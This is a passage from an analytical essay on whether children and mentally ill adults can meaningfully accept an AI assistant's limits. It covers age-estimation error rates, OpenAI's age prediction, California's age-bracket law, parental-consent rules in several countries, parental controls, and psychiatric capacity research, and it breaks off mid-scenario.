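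The best results have improved quickly. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reports that false-positive rates on photographs from applications ranged from 4.7 to 35.3 percent in NIST's first round, in May 2024. By May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7 percent, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. But image quality makes a large difference. On photographs from border crossings, the best algorithm in the 2024 round had a false-positive rate of 13 percent.

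Telling a 12-year-old from a 14-year-old is much harder than telling a 17-year-old from a 25-year-old. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* describes the October 2024 update of NIST's results, in which the lowest average error for 13- to 16-year-olds was 1.88 years. The same algorithm had a true positive rate of only 57 percent for that age group. Its false-positive rate for children aged 8 to 12 was 8.3 percent, the third-best result. Newer algorithms are probably better, but an average error of 1.88 years is almost as long as the time between a 16th and an 18th birthday.

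Averages can also hide that a method works badly for one group, so NIST breaks its results down by age, sex and region of birth. In February 2026 the lowest average error for South Asian women and girls was 2.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

Biometric Update's *NIST finds biometric age estimation effective in first benchmark, coming soon* describes a hopeful preview that NIST gave in 2024. With effective thresholds, face estimation was potentially as good as checking the birth date on an identity card. But a challenge age of 25 achieves this by sending most adults under 25, and some older people who look young, to another check. These people have already provided a picture of their face and must then produce a document, so those without one cannot pass. A child can still evade the check by using an older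 person's face.

Voices matter in age checks because young children often talk to an assistant instead of typing. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, gave general-purpose AI models recordings of American children aged 5 to 11 and asked whether the speaker was over 13. Between 2.5 and 42.5 percent of the answers were wrong, depending on the model and the type of recording. Earlier research they cite found that software built specifically to sort children's voices by age does better. Since every speaker was under 13, the study can't show how often such a check would mistake an adult for a child.

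An age check that lets a child keep trying is much weaker than its error rate suggests. On recordings with background noise, Google's Gemini was wrong in 6.1 percent of its answers. But the researchers asked it about each child 27 times, and 67.9 percent of the children passed as over 13 at least once. If the errors had been independent, about 82 percent would have passed at least once.

The provider must also decide what to do when the software gives no answer. On six-second clips, OpenAI's GPT-4o was wrong in 42.5 percent of the answers it gave, but it often refused to answer. The error rate over all attempts would fall to 14.7 percent if a service treated each refusal as a sign that the user was a child, and rise to 80.1 percent if it let those users through. Stewart and colleagues also found technical faults that produced no warning. For example, a defect in one software library caused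 Gemini to estimate a seven-year-old's age as 48.

### OpenAI's age prediction

A provider can infer a user's age from behaviour, using data it already has, without asking the user for anything. OpenAI began rolling out such a system for ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists as inputs how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. Predictions can change, so an account may move into the teen version after months in the adult one.

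When the age estimate is uncertain or the information is incomplete, OpenAI applies the safer version of ChatGPT. The user can keep using the account without proving their age, but ChatGPT restricts some material, such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic role play.

An adult who objects to being put in the teen version can appeal through Persona, an outside company that verifies ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and shares only a date of birth or an age prediction, and that OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. In January the company promised that misplaced users would always have a fast, simple way to confirm their age. But according to its help page, adults can verify at any time if a new prediction moved them out of the adult version, while other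 accounts can verify only if the option is available. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were put in the teen version and considered the appeal an invasion of privacy.

Neither the January announcement nor the help page gives an error rate. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system mistook minors for adults in roughly 12 percent of cases, according to two articles that cite its report on a planned adult mode, The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* and Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder adds "at times", so the rate may have varied, and OpenAI may have improved it since. Neither article gives the share of adults whom the system mistook for minors.

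A teenager can try to evade the system by using ChatGPT without logging in or by opening a new account with a false birth date. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, say it is unknown how well OpenAI detects teenagers who do either. A new account has almost no history, so it should get the safer default if OpenAI applies that default consistently.

Providers may not be able to tell a child's age from typed messages alone. When Stewart and colleagues gave Gemini and GPT-4o transcripts instead of the recordings of 8- to 11-year-olds, each model judged more than half of the children to be over 13. OpenAI's system also uses other signals, so this result is only weak evidence about its accuracy.

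The loss of privacy from age prediction is easy to overlook because users don't have to upload anything. The provider analyses when people use the assistant and what they discuss with it, which may include their health. An adult can stop OpenAI from predicting his age by verifying it through Persona, if his account has that option, but he then has to show his face or an identity document.

### What the error rates mean for a million users

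The figures in this example are invented. A service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10 percent, or 100,000, are minors. Its age-prediction system flags 90 percent of the minors and 5 percent of the adults:

- 90 percent of 100,000 minors is 90,000 minors flagged.
- 5 percent of 900,000 adults is 45,000 adults flagged.
- The system therefore flags 135,000 people, a third of them adults, and misses 10,000 minors.

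Adults make up a large share of the people flagged because they far outnumber minors. If only 2 percent of users were minors, as might happen on an assistant for accountants, the same system would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three-quarters of the people flagged would be adults.

Such a system typically gives each user a score, and the provider treats users who score above a chosen threshold as minors. Lowering the threshold identifies more minors but also misclassifies more adults. The table shows three settings of the invented system.

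| Threshold (invented figures) | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged | Minors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75,000 (75%) | 9,000 (1%) | 11% | 25,000 |
| Middle | 90,000 (90%) | 45,000 (5%) | 33% | 10,000 |
| Low | 97,000 (97%) | 135,000 (15%) | 58% | 3,000 |

The lower the threshold, the more adults are flagged for each additional minor caught. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 15,000 more minors and flags 36,000 more adults, or 2.4 adults for each minor. Moving from the middle to the low threshold catches another 7,000 minors and flags 90,000 more adults, or about 13 for each minor.

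Whether flagging 13 adults per minor is too many depends on what happens to the adults. A provider could reasonably accept it to protect one more child if the adults lose only violent role play until they take a selfie. Locking them out of the service until they produce a passport is much harder to justify.

At the Journal's rate of 12 percent, the system would miss 12,000 of the 100,000 minors and flag the other 88,000. The share of adults it would flag is unknown. If it were 5 percent, the hypothetical rate, adults would make up 34 percent of those flagged. If it were 15 percent, they would make up 61 percent. According to The Decoder, about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. If the 12 percent rate applied to all of them, the system would mistake about 12 million minors for adults.

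NIST's best Challenge 25 result looks far better. If the 1.7 percent rate held for every minor on the invented service, face estimation would miss only 1,700 of them. But if a fifth of the adults, 180,000 people, are between 18 and 24, most of them would fall below the challenge age. The check would then stop roughly 278,000 people, about 65 percent of them adults. Judging a method therefore requires knowing how many adults it stops as well as how many minors it misses.

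### California's four age brackets

California has decided to put the question of age to whoever sets up the device. Its Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025 as AB 1043 and amended in September 2026 by AB 1856, applies from January 1, 2027. Under the amended text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces, an operating system with an account set-up feature must ask an adult account holder for the age or birth date of the device's main user. It converts the answer into one of four brackets:

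- under 13
- 13 to 15
- 16 or 17
- 18 or over

An app's developer must request the age bracket when someone downloads and launches the app. The operating system or app store then sends the bracket, and may send only the minimum information the act requires. Before July 1, 2027, operating systems must offer a way to enter an age on devices already in use.

The law's main effect is to treat a developer who receives the signal as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that this stops developers from ignoring the presence of children on apps intended for older users. What a developer must then do for a child depends on other laws, and measures such as New York's Article 48 and the GUARD Act address those duties. Violations carry penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child if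 negligent and $7,500 if intentional.

If a developer has its own "clear and convincing" information that the signal is wrong, it must go by that information instead. A parent's entry on a family account qualifies. The text doesn't settle whether a prediction from behaviour also qualifies. In the invented example, a third of the people flagged were adults, so a flag alone seems too weak. A user's mention that she starts eighth grade on Monday is stronger evidence.

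Nobody verifies the age that the account holder enters. A 14-year-old who sets up his own laptop can declare himself an adult, and if a boy borrows his mother's tablet, apps receive her age bracket instead of his. The act doesn't require anyone to check that the adult is the child's parent either. It also leaves out operating systems whose licences let people copy, change and redistribute them. Legislators dropped a plan to cover browsers and websites, so a child who uses an assistant only through its website may send no age signal.

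The act still improves on a birth-date box in each app. A parent is more likely to be present when a family sets up a child's first phone than when the child opens a chatbot, and the act bars the companies it covers from prompting the user to change the age later.

### Protecting everyone whose age is unknown

A provider can also avoid having to find out whether a user is a minor by giving every user a child's protections. According to Lueks and colleagues, Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code lets services that children are likely to use either do this or reliably tell children from adults. Stewart and colleagues describe a similar choice in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022. OpenAI's safer default for users whose age is in doubt is a limited version of the same idea.

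On the invented service, this approach misses no minors and restricts 900,000 adults. How bad that restriction is depends on the protection. A reminder to phone a pharmacist about a reaction to an antibiotic would help the woman of forty as much as the boy of nine, and a provider can show it without knowing anyone's age. But refusing to help with a violent scene in a novel takes something legitimate away from adults and some teenagers. It makes sense to give everyone the protections that take little away from adults, and to check ages only for features that adults should have and children should not. People who want those features would then have to prove their age, which is still unfair to adults without documents, but would affect far fewer of them.

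### The dispute over universal checks

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights organisation, argues that no one should have to provide or verify their age to use the internet (EFF, 2026). Its main concern is that age checks link people's online activity to their offline identity, through data that can leak and that they can't change afterwards. It considers AB 1043 unconstitutional and expects it to obstruct lawful speech by adults and young people. It accepts that the act doesn't require verification, but predicts that the threat of fines will push operating system providers and app stores towards identity checks and face scans.

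Losing anonymity matters more with an assistant than on most websites, because people ask assistants about things they hide from everyone they know. A teenager may not ask if he has to upload an identity card first. Lueks and colleagues also point out that German law requires providers to allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where feasible and reasonable, which may conflict with age checks that depend on user accounts.

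Defenders of age assurance reply that it doesn't have to identify anyone. Lueks and colleagues mention tokens that certify an age under a pseudonym and one-time estimates that avoid a central store of identity documents. AB 1043's author, Buffy Wicks, calls her scheme "privacy-first", and a signal of "16 or 17" gives an app little information about the person. EFF's prediction about fines is also weaker under the amended act, because an operating system provider or app store that makes a good-faith effort to comply isn't liable for an erroneous signal. The act's text doesn't require developers to block anyone, although other laws might.

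Not knowing a user's age can also harm children. Many ask chatbots about their health, and a provider that never considers age will answer them as it answers adults. But keeping children out interferes with their rights to information and expression. When the film industry asked California to let developers bar minors instead of complying with the act, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that any company could then exclude children to escape its legal duties.

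EFF's case is strongest against requiring everyone to show an identity document before using a general assistant. Its case against having an adult enter an age bracket once on a phone depends mostly on what companies and legislators do next. It is reasonable to worry that they will demand proof of age, since unverified brackets will miss many children and proof is the obvious remedy.

### What an age bracket leaves open

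Even a perfectly accurate signal would give a provider only the user's age bracket. California's lowest bracket runs up to the 13th birthday, so it includes the whole age range in which Hein and colleagues found that children gain the capacity to consent. A provider that receives "under 13" can't distinguish the nine-year-old, who cannot validly accept the notice, from a 12-year-old who perhaps could. The 13-year-old's bracket also stays the same whether she is calm and asking about tides or frightened and asking about her rash.

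Age is therefore more useful for rejecting an acceptance than for upholding one. A provider that learns a user is nine has good reason to treat his acceptance as invalid without testing him, but learning that a user is 40 rules out only one of the reasons the acceptance might be invalid. For example, Persona could confirm that a man with dementia is 70, and ChatGPT would then remove the teen protections from his account, even if he could not remember the notice long enough to use it.

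## Asking parents for permission, and what it can cover

When a provider learns that a user is nine, it can no longer rely on his acceptance of the notice, and the obvious alternative is to ask a parent. Several laws already require a parent's permission for a child to use a service or for a company to use the child's data. But a parent who lets a company store her son's messages has not agreed that he should believe the assistant's replies.

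### What four laws require

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) protects American children under 13. eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* (2013), the current text of the regulation that implements it, requires an online service to obtain a parent's consent before it collects, uses or discloses a child's personal information. This applies to services directed to children and to any other service whose operator actually knows that it is collecting information from a child. The provider of a general assistant must therefore ask for a parent's consent once it knows that a user is under 13. Providers will probably learn this about many children from California's age signal.

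The Federal Trade Commission amended its Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply, according to Mondaq's *FTC Finalizes Amendments to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act Rule*. A parent can now let a company use a child's information without letting it share that information with others, unless the service depends on sharing it. Privacy lawyers and former enforcement officials say in EPIC's *How Existing Laws Apply to AI Chatbots for Kids and Teens* (2025) that chatbots are not exempt from COPPA or other consumer law.

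COPPA doesn't regulate the quality of answers. Suppose the nine-year-old asks about his rash aloud, and the service collects only the recording, uses it only to answer him and deletes it immediately. The regulation doesn't require a parent's consent in that case, even though the answer could be dangerously wrong.

In Europe the main provision is Article 8 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Conditions applicable to child's consent in relation to information society services*. It requires a parent to give or authorise consent to the processing of a child's data if the child is under 16, though member states can lower this age to 13. The requirement applies only where consent is the provider's legal basis for using the data, so a provider with another legal basis, such as a contract, does not need a parent's consent under Article 8.

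In Britain, children can consent to the processing of their data from age 13. Mondaq reports that in February 2026 the country's data protection regulator fined an online platform £14 million after an investigation found, among other things, that it had no lawful basis for processing the data of children under 13. Parent Zone's *AI chatbots* (2026), a British guide for families, describes 13 as the age at which a child can consent to "the use of online services that collect their personal data". Article 8 covers only the data, though many parents probably understand the rule the way the guide describes it.

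Italy went further in September 2025 with a national law on artificial intelligence. Under Article 4 of Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a child under 14 needs a parent's consent both to access AI and for the resulting use of data. Minors aged 14 to 17 can consent to the use of their data themselves if the information about it is easy to find and understand. Of the provisions described here, this one comes closest to a test of comprehension, but the teenager only has to be able to understand how the service uses data and the risks of that use.

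It is unclear what an AI provider must do to keep out an Italian 12-year-old who lacks parental permission. Article 4 prescribes no method of checking, and Article 3 rules out new obligations beyond those in the European Union's AI Act. *L'accesso dei minori di età ai sistemi di Intelligenza artificiale* (Montinaro, 2025) examines whether consumer law protects minors' choice to use generative AI and keeps them safe from manipulation and emotional dependence. A parent's consent to access does not remove either danger.

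China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on July 15, 2026, require a guardian's consent before a child under 14 uses a covered service and before the provider processes the child's data. An earlier draft would have required a guardian's consent for every minor (Mayer Brown, 2026). The rules cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, as many companion chatbots do. They exclude question-and-answer services, work assistants and educational tools without such interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

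China's interim measures on anthropomorphic AI interactive services prohibit providers from offering any minor a virtual relative or virtual partner, even if the parents approve. The full text is available in Japanese as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

| Law | Age below which a parent must consent | Data | Access | Reliance on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA (US) | 13 | Yes | Only indirectly, since a service may turn away a child whose parent refuses | No |
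| GDPR, Article 8 | 16, or as low as 13 under national law | Yes, if consent is the legal basis | No | No |
| Italy's AI law | 14 | Yes | Yes, for AI in general | No |
| China's rules | 14 | Yes | Yes, for human-like emotional services | No |

Permission for access comes closest to covering reliance, because a parent who lets a child use an assistant presumably expects the child to believe some of its answers. But neither the Italian article nor the Chinese one requires parents to learn how often those answers are wrong before consenting.

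### How a provider obtains a parent's consent

COPPA's regulation describes the procedure in the most detail. A provider that follows it takes roughly these steps:

1. It collects the parent's or child's name and contact details, solely in order to ask for consent. If no consent arrives within a reasonable time, it deletes them.
2. It sends the parent a notice listing the information it wants from the child, how it will use that information and who else may receive it.
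3. It obtains the parent's agreement by a method "reasonably calculated" to ensure that the person agreeing is the child's parent.
4. It begins collecting the information. The parent can review it, have it deleted or refuse further use at any time.
5. It asks again before making a material change to the way it collects, uses or discloses the information.

The accepted methods vary widely in strictness. A parent can sign and return a form, make a payment with a card that notifies the account holder, speak to trained staff by phone or video, or answer questions that a 12-year-old in the household could not. The company can also check the parent's identity document against a database or compare it with a picture of the parent's face. A company that does not disclose the child's information to others can instead use an email or text message, plus an extra step such as a second message to confirm.

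European law is much less specific. It requires "reasonable efforts" to verify the parent's consent, given the available technology (gdpr-info.eu, *Art. 8 GDPR*). In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board was still working on guidelines about children's data (EDPB, *Data Protection Day 2026*, 2026).

A 12-year-old can defeat the weakest methods by giving a second email address of his own as his parent's, then granting and confirming permission from it. A card payment or an identity check would stop him unless an adult helped, such as his 19-year-old sister. Most of the listed methods show at best that an adult took part, and none requires proof that the adult is the child's parent. Stricter checks also exclude some parents who have no bank card or identity document. Children often avoid the request for permission altogether by giving a false age.

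Parents can also agree without reading the notice. The regulation requires providers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that a parent receives it, but not to check whether the parent read it. This repeats the mistake of the physicians who equated consent with explaining things to the patient. Even a parent who reads the whole notice will learn about data but not accuracy, which the notice isn't required to cover. Because the notice must not include "unrelated, confusing, or contradictory materials", a provider that wants to warn parents about wrong medical answers should probably do so in a separate message.

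Under COPPA, a company's duty to ask parents again depends on changes in how it handles data, so a new model doesn't by itself require a new notice. A provider could replace its assistant with one that makes different mistakes about medicines without having to tell parents.

Shared devices cause a different problem. If a father approves an account for his 12-year-old daughter on the family tablet, her seven-year-old brother can use it too, and the assistant will answer him as if he were her, even though the father consented only for his daughter.

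### Linked accounts and distress alerts

Parental controls let a parent stay involved after giving permission. OpenAI introduced them for ChatGPT in September 2025. In that first version, a parent and a teenager both had to agree to link their accounts. The parent could then set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, switch off features such as voice and memory, and keep the teenager's conversations out of model training, but could not read the conversations. If the software detected possible signs of acute distress, trained staff reviewed them and could alert the parent. If the teenager unlinked the accounts, OpenAI notified the parent.

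Google lets children under 13 use its Gemini assistant with a parent's permission through Family Link, its service for managing children's accounts. Parent Zone describes the controls and content filters as strict.

Parental controls are also becoming a legal requirement, for example in China and under Adam's Law, an American measure on children's chatbots. China requires providers of human-like services to let guardians receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. If a user is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in and promptly notify the user's guardian or emergency contact.

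Many families may not use such controls when they are optional. In January 2024 Evan Spiegel, the head of the messaging app Snapchat, told a US Senate committee that about 200,000 parents used its family controls. The app had about 20 million teenage users in the United States at the time, or roughly one hundred for every parent using the controls. The share could be higher for AI assistants, since parents may worry more about AI than about messaging, but comparable figures are scarce.

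Linked accounts also don't cover a teenager who logs out or switches to another company's assistant. The alerts respond to signs of danger in the child's messages, not to errors in the assistant's replies, which are the risk that a notice describes. So a calm 14-year-old who receives a wrong answer about a medicine will not trigger an alert.

### What a parent can decide for a child

There is a good case for asking parents. They usually know the child better than any company does, care more about what happens to him, and have to deal with the consequences. A mother may know that her son believes whatever he reads, or that her daughter checks everything twice. Parents already choose a child's school and doctor, so it would be strange for them to have no say over an assistant. Asking them also lets them know that the child is using one, so they can set rules, such as no questions about health.

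Parents' authority to consent for a child exists for the child's benefit, which limits what it can cover. A father can reasonably accept the risk that an assistant will occasionally give his son a wrong answer about the tides, because the help benefits the boy and one error does little harm. He cannot make it acceptable for a company to give his son careless advice about medicines. China's ban on virtual partners for minors applies the same principle, since it treats the harm as one parents have no right to accept for their child.

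Even for reasonable risks, a parent's permission covers less when a child uses an assistant than when he has an operation. When a mother consents to her son's surgery, she makes the decision, so her understanding of the risks is what matters. When she lets him use an assistant, she decides only that he may ask it questions. He then decides whether to believe each answer, usually when she isn't there. *The Rise of AI Companions*, a policy brief from the Canadian children's hospital SickKids, summarises research in which children were less likely to challenge responses or identify errors when talking to an AI system than when talking to people.

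His mother could teach him beforehand to question the answers. Parent Zone compares this to teaching a child to cross the road, which is good advice and probably does more for him than any consent form. But if the lesson works, his own understanding protects him, and the provider still has no evidence that he has it.

Parents may not understand the product well either. Parent Zone recommends that they try the chatbot themselves. A father who spends an evening asking it about recipes and holidays will learn that it is fluent and mostly right, but not how it responds to a frightened child late at night. He may also overestimate his child, as parents in the Dutch research tended to.

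The parent's presence when the assistant answers matters most. A mother who reads an explanation of the tides with her nine-year-old can question claims that he would accept. If she approved the account months earlier and is not there when he reads the answer, the provider has her permission, but no adult is judging the answer.

### A teenager's claim to confidential help

Involving parents can harm teenagers who need help with something they cannot raise at home. A 15-year-old who thinks she may be pregnant, or a boy who has not told his family that he is gay, may stop asking for help if a parent will find out, and even a summary of topics could reveal what they are hiding.

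Medical law often protects this kind of privacy through its exceptions for mature minors and for certain kinds of care. Similarly, under recital 38 in the GDPR's preamble, a parent's consent should not be necessary for preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child. A chatbot run by a children's helpline might qualify, but a general-purpose assistant probably would not, although a teenager may use it for the same purpose.

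The comparison with a doctor is limited, because a doctor who keeps a teenager's secret has been trained to notice danger and has a duty to act on it. SickKids cites a simulation study in which four in ten chatbots offering therapeutic support endorsed at least half of the harmful ideas put to them. A teenager who confides only in a chatbot like that may be worse off than one who has an awkward conversation with his father. This is a good reason for assistants to direct teenagers to human help, but a much weaker reason to let parents read the conversations, because a teenager who expects his parents to read them will probably use another assistant or ask nobody.

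A minor's claim to confidentiality is strongest when the parent is the danger. If a girl of 15 writes that her stepfather hits her, an alert to his linked account could provoke more violence. Even a vague message that she seems distressed may lead him to demand to know what she has been saying. Children under 13 have even less protection, because COPPA entitles parents to review any personal information a service has collected from them, and the eCFR text contains no exception for a parent the child has accused. To protect a child's safety, a company may collect the child's contact details without prior parental consent, but it must then make reasonable efforts to notify a parent. China's rules at least allow the provider to call an emergency contact instead of the guardian, which helps if the child has been able to name someone else.

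A provider can avoid part of this conflict by telling a teenager, before the accounts are linked, what the parent will see and what will trigger an alert. Ordinary worries, including embarrassing ones, are seldom a reason to tell anyone. When a teenager's life seems at risk, alerting a parent is usually right, because most parents will help and a delay could be worse than the loss of trust. But if the conversation suggests the parent is the cause of the danger, the provider should instead contact another trusted adult, emergency services or child-protection services. Software will sometimes misread such a conversation, so a trained person should make that decision.

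### A question about medicine at midnight

A 14-year-old boy uses an assistant on an account his mother approved and linked to her own. He has a heavy cold, and at midnight, while his mother is asleep, he asks the assistant whether he can take a cold remedy from the bathroom cabinet with the antidepressant his doctor prescribed last month.

Her permission allows him to use the assistant. Depending on where they live, it may also be needed for the use of his data. He is too old for COPPA to apply, and in Britain and Italy he can consent to the use of his data himself. In a country that keeps the GDPR's default age of 16, the provider needs her authorisation if it relies on consent. Her permission also tells the provider that an adult takes an interest in his use of the assistant, so it can suggest that he wake her.

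The mother's permission does not show that her son understands the assistant's reply may be wrong, or that he will remember this when he wants to get back to sleep. She gave it months ago, probably with homework in mind and before he was taking the antidepressant. She may not know that some cold remedies are unsafe with some antidepressants, and if she does, she isn't awake to tell him. He is not in distress, so there will be no alert. If she had blocked the assistant after ten o'clock, it could not have given him a wrong answer, but it could not have correctly warned him either, and he might have taken the tablet without asking anyone.

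His own acceptance of the notice does not count as accepting the risk of a mistake, just as the 13-year-old girl's did not when she asked about her rash at night, so the provider should answer as if nobody had accepted that risk. A good reply would tell him that some of these combinations are dangerous, and that he should not take the remedy until a pharmacist or an out-of-hours nurse has checked the names of both medicines. It would also suggest waking his mother, and tell him to get urgent medical help if he has already taken the remedy and feels unwell. If he replies that he can't wake her because she would hit him, the assistant should still help him reach a nurse, and the provider should not send an alert to her account.

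## Judging consent in a mental-health crisis

A parent's permission can't support an adult's consent, so when mental illness casts doubt on an adult's acceptance of an assistant's limits, the provider has to consider whether he has the capacity to consent. Researchers have measured capacity in psychiatric hospitals for decades, nearly always for decisions about treatment. Their results are evidence against treating everyone with a serious diagnosis as unable to accept a notice about those limits.

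### How many psychiatric patients can decide

*Mental capacity in psychiatric patients* (Okai, Owen and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 37 papers. In the 12 inpatient studies that classified patients as either having or lacking capacity, the share who lacked it ranged from 10 to 95 percent, with a median of 29 percent. The range is partly due to differences in the standard used, since the 95 percent figure comes from a study that held 40 voluntary patients to a high standard. *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* (Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 215 people, of whom 1.9 percent were totally incapable according to their scores on the MacArthur interview and 34.9 percent lacked capacity under Irish legal criteria.

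Other research has found higher rates of incapacity. King's College London's *New study into decision-making capacity in patients admitted to psychiatric hospitals* (2008), which summarises work by Gareth Owen's team, reports that 40 percent of patients could decide about treatment when they arrived, so 60 percent could not. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* (Calcedo-Barba, Fructuoso and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 review by Lepping and colleagues that put incapacity at 45 percent in psychiatric settings and 34 percent in ordinary medical ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. A provider that doubts whether psychiatric patients can consent therefore has almost as much reason to doubt whether people in hospital with a physical illness can.

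How many patients have capacity depends on the condition, though. Owen's team found that 81 percent of patients with schizophrenia lacked capacity, as did 97 percent of those with mania, a state of abnormally high energy that often brings grandiose ideas. But a later review covered by Calcedo-Barba and colleagues found that 48 percent of people with schizophrenia had capacity.

*Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, a study of hospital records, reports the results by diagnosis and shows how rarely staff recorded an assessment.

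| Diagnosis | Admissions with a recorded assessment | Share of those assessed who lacked capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder | 11.8% | 69.0% |
| Schizophrenia | 14.0% | 67.1% |
| Depression and neurotic disorders | 6.5% | 52.6% |
| Substance misuse | 3.0% | 43.1% |
| Personality disorders | 6.1% | 29.1% |

Staff probably assessed the patients they had doubts about, so the last column overstates incapacity among all patients with these diagnoses. The study also found that more than half of the assessed voluntary patients, who had agreed to be in hospital, lacked capacity. A patient who agrees to a proposal gives staff little reason to check whether he understands it. An AI provider likewise has little reason to check whether a user understands the notice if he accepts it and keeps typing.

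These percentages don't apply directly to users of an AI assistant. Calcedo-Barba and colleagues note that most of the evidence comes from hospitals and much less from people living in the community, where most users are. Marcó-García and colleagues conclude that a diagnosis alone is not enough to judge capacity, and an AI provider often has less information than that, perhaps only a user's passing mention of a diagnosis.

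### How each ability can fail

A delusion, a false belief held firmly against all evidence, can leave understanding intact but destroy appreciation. A man who believes that an intelligence agency is contacting him through his phone might read that the assistant "is not a person" and repeat this correctly, but think the agency wrote it as a cover story. Mania can have a similar effect. A woman convinced that she has overturned modern physics may accept that the assistant makes mistakes with other people and still take its praise as proof.

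Psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, also affects understanding. Calcedo-Barba and colleagues summarise a review of 23 studies in which more severe psychotic symptoms went with poorer understanding (a correlation of −0.45) and, less strongly, with poorer reasoning (−0.31) and appreciation (−0.23). They say these impairments are temporary and lessen when information is simpler. A plainer notice could therefore help some psychotic users, but it would not help the man who thinks an agency wrote it.

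Severe depression can distort how a person weighs options. A depressed man may understand that a crisis line could get help for him and the assistant cannot, but see no point in phoning because he is certain nothing will work. This distortion is easy to miss. Olié, Catanzaro and colleagues (2023), in *The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients*, quote an older warning that depression "masquerades as 'Just the way I would think if it happened to me'".

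It is unclear how often depression removes capacity. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* cites research in which only 5.4 percent of depressed inpatients had impaired understanding and 7.6 percent had impaired reasoning. When Olié and colleagues interviewed 60 depressed inpatients in France, 60 percent fell below their threshold for understanding, 53 percent for reasoning and 30 percent for appreciation. Different thresholds probably explain part of the gap. Appreciation was the least affected ability in the French sample, although earlier research had suggested that depression affects it most. A provider therefore can't tell which ability is likely to be impaired just from knowing that a user is depressed.

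Panic could plausibly narrow a person's attention, so that she reads the assistant's answer and never looks at the notice beneath it. But the inpatient research doesn't support treating anxiety itself as a sign of incapacity. Marcó-García and colleagues found that anxiety and depression were the only symptoms associated with better capacity. The comparison was with other inpatients, many of them psychotic or manic, and it doesn't show how well anyone decides during a panic attack.

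A suicidal user's choice may be hard to identify, even though anyone who can type seems able to express one. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) say in *Suicide risk assessment* that suicidal people are typically ambivalent and that their suicidal thoughts vary considerably in intensity. A user may ask for help at ten o'clock and reject it half an hour later, and it may be unclear which message expresses his choice.

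### Whether suicidal intent proves incapacity

Some writers think a wish to die is itself a sign that a person lacks the capacity to decide. Their best argument is that the wish often rests on false beliefs. If a man is sure that his family would be better off without him and that he will always feel as he does now, he may reason clearly from both beliefs and still fail to appreciate his situation. *Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering* reports that writers on assisted death worry about distortions such as the sense of being a burden. Some of them think capacity is so hard to assess in these cases that they would rule out psychiatric suffering as a ground for assisted death.

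A little evidence supports them. Olié and colleagues interviewed depressed patients and found that those who had ever attempted suicide scored lower on appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice, even after adjusting for the severity of their depression. But the interviews concerned treatment decisions, and having attempted suicide in the past is different from intending it now.

The opposing argument is that suicidal intent does not prove incapacity, because capacity depends on how a person makes a choice rather than on what they choose. If it did, no assessment could ever find that a suicidal person had capacity. *Rational Suicide, Euthanasia, and the Very Old* cites a definition under which suicide is rational if the person can reason, has enough information and a realistic view of the world, and acts according to their own essential interests. It adds that having depression does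 not make a choice irrational. Countries that allow assisted death require the patient to have capacity, which makes sense only if some people who ask to die have it.

*Concepts of mental capacity for patients requesting assisted suicide* analysed evidence given to the British Commission on Assisted Dying and found no agreement among experts on how severe depression must be to affect capacity. One witness thought major depression doesn't automatically remove capacity but is "highly likely to influence your decision-making".

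The opponents are right that suicidal intent alone cannot settle whether a person has the capacity to consent, since assessing them would then be pointless. But it is a strong reason to examine closely whether they appreciate their situation and can weigh their options, and a chatbot provider can't do that properly.

The provider can usually act without settling the dispute. Capacity is specific to each decision, and here the decision is whether to rely on an assistant's reply. Suggesting a crisis line to a suicidal user doesn't override his wishes, whether or not he has capacity. The dispute matters much more if the provider wants to alert someone against his wishes, because a person with capacity normally has the right to refuse help.

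### Accepting the terms when well, relying on them when ill

A woman with bipolar disorder opens an account with an AI assistant in March, when she is well. She reads the notice and understands it well enough to explain it to a friend. In July she is manic and sleeping three hours a night. She asks the assistant whether she still needs her medication and whether to put her savings into a business she thought of that morning.

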